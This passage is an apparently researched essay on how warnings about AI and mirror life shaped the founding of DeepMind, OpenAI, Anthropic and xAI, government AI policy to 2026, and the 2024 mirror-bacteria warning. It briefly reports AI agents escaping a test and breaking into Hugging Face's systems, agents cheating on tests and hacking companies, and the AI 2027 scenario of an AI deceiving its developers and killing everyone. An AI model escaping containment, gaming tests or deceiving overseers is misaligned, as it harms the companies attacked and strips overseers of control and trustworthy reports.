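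For researchers, the mission partly made up for lower pay. According to Brockman's figures from February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year and was paying another candidate $800,000. OpenAI originally offered its founding team $175,000, then raised this to $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock the day after the launch. DeepMind was preparing counteroffers at the time, and Altman reported that the recruits were in high spirits because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. People who turned down that much money presumably believed in OpenAI, though they may have valued its openness and the freedom it gave them as much as safety.

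At DeepMind, Legg chose colleagues partly by talking to people about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, according to TIME. He wanted to see how they reacted, because many of them found the idea "completely bonkers". This is an effective way to find people who believe in AGI, but those who want to build it are much easier to hire than those who want to make it safe. DeepMind took on its first safety researcher in about 2013, and he agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Legg also told Patel that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group", but this almost certainly wasn't true in its first few years.

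Altman's closest colleagues were also unsure of his motives. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. A later exhibit, an email of October 2022 reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows that his thinking could be commercial. In it, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that it release a small model for home computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Limiting the number of AI developers would certainly benefit OpenAI, though it might also improve safety.

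### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the rest of the message, given in Smoking Robot (2023), he credited Yudkowsky with interesting "many of us" in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". In a follow-up he wrote that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

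Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he witnessed OpenAI's founding firsthand, and his claim about DeepMind fits Mallaby's account of the introduction to Thiel. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom appears in the published 2015 emails between Altman and Musk. Yudkowsky's influence on both men was probably indirect, through *Superintelligence*, which drew heavily on his work. "More than anyone else" is an exaggeration, given what the inventors of deep learning contributed.

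Yudkowsky had already condemned the launch of OpenAI. He had written that it "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that this outweighed everything else the people involved had done in their lives. He blamed Musk in particular for wrecking what he saw as the beginnings of cooperation in the field. On this view, the warnings were sound and the founders drew the wrong conclusion from them. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it does not contradict Altman, who was talking about cause and effect.

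Some people who worried about AI did not see the danger at the time. The physicist Max Tegmark, who ran the institute that had received $10 million from Musk, treated OpenAI's creation as good news in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

### Deep learning without DeepMind and OpenAI

Deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn from examples, rose to prominence without help from DeepMind or OpenAI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, including Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest called ImageNet by a wide margin. The following year, Google bought their start-up and Facebook opened an AI laboratory. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. None of these people needed Yudkowsky to persuade them that AI was worth pursuing, and the salaries in Brockman's email show how hard large companies were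 already competing for researchers.

Legg accepts that DeepMind has "accelerated capabilities" but thinks most of what it did would soon have happened without it. He points out that the field is much bigger than DeepMind, and that researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has just had it. Legg has a stake in this view, but physicists working on the chain reaction in 1939 had the same experience.

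DeepMind and OpenAI added little money by industry standards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent when OpenAI began. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. This was a bargain for a nonprofit, but the sum was small for Google. Early money mattered more to DeepMind because there were so few other sources in 2010.

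They also didn't add many researchers to the field, since they mostly hired people who would have worked on AI elsewhere. But where those people worked could matter a good deal. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk takes credit for recruiting Sutskever and says that Page never spoke to him again. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, he would have worked at a company that had more computers but proved much more hesitant to release what it built.

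Their largest contribution was probably the belief that AGI was near enough to aim for. DeepMind openly made AGI its goal when the term was still on the fringe, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which Legg says "changed some people's minds". OpenAI then bet on scale. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by henryaj, relies on the journalist Karen Hao for the story of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In her account, Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who was worried about AI risk and later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer. Many colleagues doubted that this would work or preferred to scale up more gradually.

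The essay argues that it is not obvious anyone else would have spent millions on training language models at that time, though it concedes that nobody knows. DeepMind provides some evidence for this, because it had the money and the talent but underestimated the value of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Google had the transformer but assumed the public would not put up with a chatbot that made things up. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that this was a mistake.

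OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Mallaby, it rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Afterwards, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". A few months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". A false alarm about a competitor thus helped to start the most intense phase of the race, as false alarms about Germany had earlier spurred governments.

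Without OpenAI, somebody would still have built large language models, since the method was public and hardware was improving every year. The delay might have been a couple of years, and perhaps longer for consumer products. Another billionaire with no fear of AI might also have founded a competitor to Google, for example to break its monopoly. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer of his book is not convinced, because most of what Mallaby describes is a race that Musk and Altman started.

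Some people in the field think the acceleration was worth it, because founders who had at least thought about the danger ended up in charge of the leading laboratories. They believe AGI would otherwise have come from finance, or from companies that had never considered the risk. Tallinn invested in the hope of this outcome. Their argument would be good if the founders' concern had continued to guide what the companies did, but what happened to Google's promises to DeepMind suggests that it did not.

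Concern about AI made the most difference in 2010, when Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Summit circle. If DeepMind had found no backer, Google would still have had excellent AI researchers in 2015, but there would have been no company openly trying to build AGI for Musk to fear, and Altman would have found it much harder to persuade him to fund OpenAI.

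## Anthropic, later AI companies and government policy, 2021–2026

Sam Altman helped found OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to build AGI. Five years later, in late 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues, and early in 2021 they founded a competitor, Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, cites someone who spoke to Amodei at the time and said that Amodei distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amodei would say only that he and his co-founders trusted one another.

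### Why Anthropic builds AI

Anthropic's founders thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, and they started a company to build it. Their fullest explanation, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), starts with the forecast that AI would match people at most intellectual tasks, possibly within a decade. They expected this because the computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and more computing power reliably produced more capable models. The founders wrote that they might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for what they expected.

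They also argued that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable of their time. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would probably need them to prove it. Anthropic promised that if nobody could make advanced AI safe, it would collect the evidence and raise the alarm. Amodei told Perrigo that he could not yet credibly warn officials of "a clear and present danger".

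Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet" in a later passage, which the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes. The company reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Anthropic acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on obsolete systems. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic's strategy depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. That was easier to believe in 2021 than in 2015, when Altman made the same assumption, and part of the reason was the work Anthropic's founders had done at OpenAI.

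### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI announced in 2019 and 2020. According to Karen Hao, his interest began with safety. His team had been teaching AI systems to follow human preferences in simple simulations. He wanted a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, and larger language models seemed like the way to get one.

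In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues published scaling laws, equations that relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They found that each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 11%. The improvement was modest but very regular, so a company could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. henryaj argues that this predictability made it possible to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

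By Hao's account, Amodei saw dangers in language models but thought OpenAI should scale them up as fast as possible and not release them immediately, so that the company would have time to make them safe before anyone else caught up. This plan required OpenAI to keep its lead and to control its own releases. In June 2020 the company began offering commercial access to GPT-3. Amodei and others later complained to board members that Altman had let them think they had a say in decisions he had already made.

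GPT-3 also encouraged competitors. Researchers at Google and Facebook asked for more computing power to build large language models, but their executives mostly held back until ChatGPT. DeepMind put more resources into such models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI's safety team, had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling, in effect spreading an attention hazard from one laboratory to another.

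Another safety technique proved commercially valuable. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the AI learns to produce outputs that model rates highly. OpenAI later used this technique to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. henryaj considers both human feedback and scaling laws essential to building the technology their inventors feared.

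Others would quite likely have developed training with human feedback anyway, because it solved a problem every chatbot developer had. The case that GPT-3 sped up AI development is stronger, because Google could have built something similar first and did not.

### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic's earliest funding came largely from people who were worried about AI. In 2021 it raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind in the hope of displacing less careful investors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested. According to Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried led a further $580 million round in 2022. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud. He, Tallinn and Moskovitz all had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective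 ways of doing good. Its members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

Anthropic was a new company when Tallinn led its funding round in 2021, so he could hardly have been displacing careless investors. But its team had built GPT-3 and would probably have found other backers, perhaps a year or two later or on worse terms. Investors who feared AI helped Anthropic start, but it no longer depended on them by the middle of 2024, when it had raised more than $7 billion, much of it from Amazon and Google.

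### Claude and the release of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided not to release it. In 2023 it explained that it had prioritized safety research and tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. Amodei has since given a more specific reason. "We were worried that it would kick off an arms race," he said in a podcast interview in early 2026, according to NDTV. He had told Perrigo much the same in 2024, adding that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which makes his explanation more credible.

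OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah supports Sebastian Mallaby's claim that a rumour about Anthropic hurried the release. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and ordered staff to prepare a chatbot as quickly as possible. One source recalled suddenly having to "ship this in two weeks".

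Kim and Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, remember the decision differently. In techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), a copy of a feature from The Verge, they say that some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished. They say John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, cast the deciding vote, and that he agreed with Altman that people should get to use AI soon. The feature also mentions reports that other staff feared losing to competitors. Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* summarises early *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged.

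These accounts are compatible. Schulman was already working on a chat interface, and Altman's belief in early public use would explain why he was willing to release an unfinished product. The rumour explains why he released it in November. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to the March date, fear of Anthropic brought the launch forward by about four months.

The rumour was right that Claude existed, and henryaj notes that Anthropic had already let some outsiders try it, but the company was not about to launch it publicly. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid provoking its competitors, but news of the model provoked OpenAI anyway. Anthropic might have reassured OpenAI by announcing that it had no plans to release Claude, but it would then have had to explain why, and saying that the model was too capable to release would also have been a signalling hazard.

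### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk responded to ChatGPT by calling for a pause and starting another AI company. He signed an open letter, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had helped to fund the institute. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced the company that July.

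A six-month pause would have helped xAI, a newcomer with no model of its own. Musk also had a safety argument for the company, that an AI designed to seek the truth about the universe would find people too interesting to destroy. This argument is much less developed than Anthropic's, but it leads to the same decision. Nobody paused, and by late 2024 xAI was running one of the world's largest AI supercomputers in Memphis, Tennessee. The letter did not cause Musk to found xAI, since he had been hearing warnings about AI for a decade, but he endorsed its warning and acted against it in the same month.

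Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 after disputes over safety and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence, which spared them the commercial pressure that had hurried ChatGPT. They also planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they raised $1 billion within a few months. A company with no products gives its competitors less to react to, but this one still uses people and computers to try to build something its founders consider dangerous.

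### What safety-minded people contributed

Critics of Anthropic argue that people who feared AI supplied the talent, money and legitimacy that its development needed. Some of them worked on GPT-3 and then at Anthropic, a competitor to OpenAI. People sympathetic to their concerns funded Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, recommended it to engineers.

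The point about legitimacy is harder to measure. The critics say that people worried about AI would have opposed a company with no interest in safety if it had scaled up language models so quickly, but that many of them hesitated because respected safety researchers were doing the work. Anthropic's safety research may also have led people to think that somebody was handling the problem.

Amodei's theory is that Anthropic makes other companies safer through a "race to the top". In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the release of more capable models to stronger safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

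Some evidence supports Strait's worry. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into levels of risk and promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level's safeguards without publicly defining the fourth. A spokesperson said an October 2024 revision had replaced the earlier system. Anthropic had also declined to support the original version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, partly because it would have let the state sue companies over inadequate safety plans before any harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

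Defenders reply that without these people, less careful companies would have led the field. This argument is strong for the period after ChatGPT, when Google, Meta and Chinese companies were all spending heavily, but weaker for 2019 and 2020. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without first explaining what it would be good for. Chinese investors began funding very large models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT showed there was a market.

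Another defence is that earlier scaling made progress less abrupt. Computer chips improve every year whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If developers hold back, they build up a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused computing power that somebody can later exploit all at once. In a hypothetical case, companies will eventually train a model with 10,000 times today's computing power. If they start now and increase computing power tenfold a year, they get there in four years and can study three intermediate generations on the way. If nobody starts for three years and one rich company then makes the whole jump in a year, the final model arrives on the same date with almost no warning.

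Christiano has written that he thinks this effect was real, and he guesses that it was worth more than all the extra safety research people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. But orders from AI companies led Nvidia and its suppliers to expand chip production enormously, whereas the example assumes that the same chips would exist either way. Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 and was soon asking investors in the Middle East to pay for new chip factories, which would have increased the computing power available for the next jump. Early scaling probably gave researchers more intermediate models to study, but it also made the most powerful ones arrive sooner.

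Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI has continued to speed up both companies' work. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Daily Sabah reports that later that year Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI succeed with them. When Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became popular in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Each company would have worked on these products without the other, though perhaps less urgently.

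The critics are therefore more convincing about what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI than about the company they started. If nobody had founded Anthropic, ChatGPT would probably have appeared a few months later than it did, and Google and Meta would have responded in much the same way.

### AI as a national race

Some warnings to governments have described AI as a technology that could decide which country dominates the world. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that it would automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence would give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. He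 also predicted that the government would eventually run an AI project like the Manhattan Project.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and several colleagues. In this month-by-month story, an American company sees signs that its AI is deceiving it but fears losing its lead over China. In one ending the company presses on and the AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other the company slows down and humanity survives. The scenario is a warning against racing, but a reader who ignored the warning could still learn that the race might be over within a few years and that a lead of a few months could decide it.

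Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His answers are good evidence that he read the scenario, but they do not show that it gave him his worry about China, which was already common in Washington.

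The evidence that *Situational Awareness* influenced policy is mostly timing. In November 2024, five months after it appeared, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commission may have been influenced by Aschenbrenner, by the AI companies or by its own long-standing concern with China. The American government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT and well before either publication, so it already saw AI as a contest.

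AI companies have also encouraged this view. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told a forum at the Capitol that underestimating China on AI would be "a chronically stupid thing" to do, and asked the government to invest in computing. Amodei told Perrigo that the United States had to stay ahead of its adversaries but also needed reasonable safeguards. Politicians can easily accept the advice about staying ahead and neglect the safeguards.

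### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so much better at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. This is a sensible way to warn about a danger that defenders can reduce. By announcing the model, Anthropic also told every other AI company and every government what such a model could do.

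The warning got the American government's attention. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the response to Mythos set off a dispute over who was in charge. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent had become more involved in AI policy after banks warned that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure, including the systems banks use to send one another money. The administration acted more slowly than Bessent wanted, and on 21 May it again postponed an executive order on AI.

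It is less clear whether the announcement led Anthropic's competitors to build models that were equally good at hacking. OpenAI reported major gains in cybersecurity when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and earlier that summer some of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a model that is good at programming tends to be good at finding flaws in programs, and every leading company was already trying to improve its models' programming.

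Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. On that trend, someone would have reached the same level by around November 2026 without a warning, so a warning in April could have brought a rival's model forward by only a few months. A competing company's internal decision after April to spend more on hacking capabilities would show that it did, but similar test results later in the year would not.

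Even if rivals copied Mythos, they may have been responding to the model rather than the warning. Anthropic could not have sold access to Mythos, or even shared it with defenders, without revealing roughly how capable it was.

### The request for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI systems that do AI research. They warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

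Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories the next day, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Notebookcheck also lists Sutskever and DeepMind's Shane Legg. A copy of the list made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

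The signatories wanted governments to create an option to slow down, though they did not ask anyone to stop, and they explained why no company or country would take that option alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by going faster whatever its competitors do, although all of them might prefer that everyone went more slowly. Amodei had used the same comparison to explain why he held back Claude in 2022. His restraint did not work because OpenAI had made no matching promise.

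This warning differed from the ones that had inspired these people to start companies. In 2015 Altman had told Musk that nobody could stop AI and that they should therefore build it. The signatories treated the pressure to build as the problem and asked for help from the government, the one institution that might be able to change it. They kept building in the meantime. Asking the government to slow everyone down may carry little risk for a company that expects it to refuse.

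Some of their colleagues had lost patience by September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar OpenAI resignation message in 2024. He thinks public anger about data centres had made people receptive to the post, and points out that a message can spread widely because it is already spreading, whether or not it is true.

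### Bessent's refusal to pause

At an event held by the conservative website Breitbart on 8 September, the day Coxon announced his resignation, Bessent rejected the idea of a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" in that case.

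Bessent had been moving towards this position all year. In April he estimated that America's lead was only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In June he said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He was also the official who had complained that the government was responding too slowly to Mythos. He had taken at least some of the warnings seriously, and he seems to have concluded that the technology was too powerful for America to risk coming second.

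His fear had a firmer basis than the American fear of a German atomic bomb. Chinese companies were building advanced AI, and henryaj describes an open Chinese model from the summer of 2026 as nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best. Bessent's claim that China would not pause was weaker. He may have been right that it would not pause alone, but *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for an international effort to find a way for both countries to stop together, and his claim did not address that.

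The Treasury secretary probably would not have favoured a pause even if nobody had warned him about AI. If he had thought of it as an ordinary industry, he would still have wanted American companies to beat Chinese ones. The warnings may have made him speak of the race in more desperate terms, but they also gave him a reason to negotiate that he would not have had with an ordinary industry.

### Laws, commitments and talks

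The warnings did produce some regulation. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

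These laws make development more visible but do not limit its speed. By 2026, legislators were relying on incidents as well as predictions. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies, and calls them a "warning shot". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of warning about AI in public while trying to weaken proposals for compulsory audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere.

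The federal government chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. That would be a real change if the auditors are independent and the companies listen to them, but the accord does not provide the means of slowing down that the companies' employees had requested.

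While talk of a race continued, the United States and China also discussed AI safeguards. In May, during a summit in Beijing, the two governments discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other private groups from misusing the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Bessent's view that China was interested only because America was ahead. Eight days after he ruled out a pause, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that he was willing to discuss shared dangers at a meeting that weekend. By November the two countries had a regular dialogue. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), they will compare methods of testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, but neither has promised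 to slow down.

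## The 2024 warning about mirror life

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, asking other scientists not to create mirror life unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Mirror life does not exist yet, but some of the 38 authors had spent years working towards it. Before publishing, the group discussed whether a warning might attract people who would build it, and they explained in writing why they went ahead.

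Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms use right-handed units in their DNA and left-handed ones in their proteins, and a mirror organism would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so Adamala and colleagues feared that people, animals and plants would be unable to fight off mirror bacteria. They also feared that many natural enemies of bacteria would not attack the mirror forms. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

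### How the concern spread

The fear was more than thirty years old. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes a 1992 warning, also in *Science*, that the "synthesisers of life" should consider the matter in detail before getting started. That warning seems to have neither slowed nor sped up the work. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman recalls that synthetic biologists did not take such warnings seriously, because mirror microbes were so far beyond anything chemists could make.

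In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. They considered mirror bacteria a strong contender. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who works on synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, says in Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). He also remembers that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the foundation made two grants that year, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards synthetic mirror cells.

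Around the same time, someone at Open Philanthropy suggested looking into the risks. This funder, which has ties to effective altruism, had been studying catastrophic biological dangers since about 2016. It began funding research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to Relman, hoping he would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he later consulted.

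Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then worked with a group of researchers who tried to show that mirror life would not be catastrophic. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He then looked closer and saw that several earlier steps in an immune response also depend on handedness. Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding, was embarrassed that she had not raised the danger herself. Glass said that he "started feeling ill" as he realised where two decades of his own work might lead.

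In the second half of 2024, the scientists briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments, and research funders in the United States and Brazil. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly, although several authors worked in China. By the time the article appeared, many of the people most likely to build mirror life had had months to challenge the argument, and several governments had heard it directly from the scientists, so they knew why Americans were suddenly worried.

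### The decision to publish

The authors released the long *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* alongside the article. It conceded that publication would draw attention to a destructive possibility, and that publicity is not always the best response to a threat. The authors published anyway because they expected well-meaning scientists to create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. Many researchers had long hoped to do so, and funders in the United States, China, Germany and the European Union had supported mirror biology. These researchers did not want to hurt anyone, so hearing about the danger would give them a reason to stop.

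A malicious reader, by contrast, could do very little with the warning. The authors thought that success within a decade would take a large budget and many skilled scientists, in an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. One co-author, James Smith, now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that several of the scientists helped to found. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. A small group could not pay for that and would have to wait for legitimate laboratories to do most of the work, so persuading those laboratories to stop would obstruct the group as well.

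This reasoning depends on the technology being far off. Smith said that most synthetic biologists working on the subject expect it to take 10 to 30 years, but that George Church, a Harvard geneticist and another co-author, thought it might take only a couple of years. If Church is right, the scientists had less time to agree on restrictions than they thought, and a rich attacker would not have to wait as long. Mark Davis, a Stanford immunologist and co-author, argued that the long delay was a reason to speak early. "By thinking about it now, we can prevent that future completely," he told Stanford University (2024).

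Hardly anyone stood to gain from mirror life itself. Mirror-image molecules may be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without a mirror cell. The authors proposed no new restrictions on that work. Smith expected little commercial interest in mirror organisms and thought people had wanted to build them mainly because it would be a beautiful technical achievement. A scientist who accepted the warning would therefore have little reason to build mirror life safely before someone careless did.

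It is less clear that the authors needed to involve the public. Smith said that everyone who had previously said they wanted to make mirror life had joined the discussions and now opposed it. If so, private conversations had already persuaded the people most likely to build it, and publication mainly informed strangers, some of whom might be dangerous. But private agreement would not have bound future graduate students, or funders in countries that nobody had briefed. Leo Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939 failed because one laboratory in Paris refused to take part. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay that appeared with the news, argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it".

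The authors also had less to hide than Szilard, because the general idea had been in print since 1992. Publishing in 2024 was mainly an attention hazard, meaning that it could draw notice to an idea already available. The hazard was greater than that of a passing remark in an old journal because dozens of eminent scientists had put their names to the warning.

### What funders and governments did

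In February 2025, nearly 100 people at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. The *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) summarises a further meeting that the Institut Pasteur hosted that June. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In a brief published by the United Nations University in March 2026, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board considered the risks of mirror molecules low but called those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

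Some of this activity came from the people who had issued the warning. The US National Academies say they held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which receives some of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The workshop included more than one view, though. Its proceedings attribute each point to individual speakers, some of whom stressed the uncertainty or suggested that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism from ever replicating.

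Funders have gone further than governments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have ruled out funding research leading to a mirror microorganism. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. British officials have written that countries should prevent the creation of mirror life, and a German expert committee endorsed the analysis of the risks. Yet *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, by Parker, Crawford and colleagues, said at the end of July 2026 that governments had still not set out policy responses.

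Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. He told Ireland that a ban on research aimed directly at mirror life was "a simple ask". Such a ban would be the easiest restriction to accept, because hardly anyone still defends that research.

### Researchers who disagree

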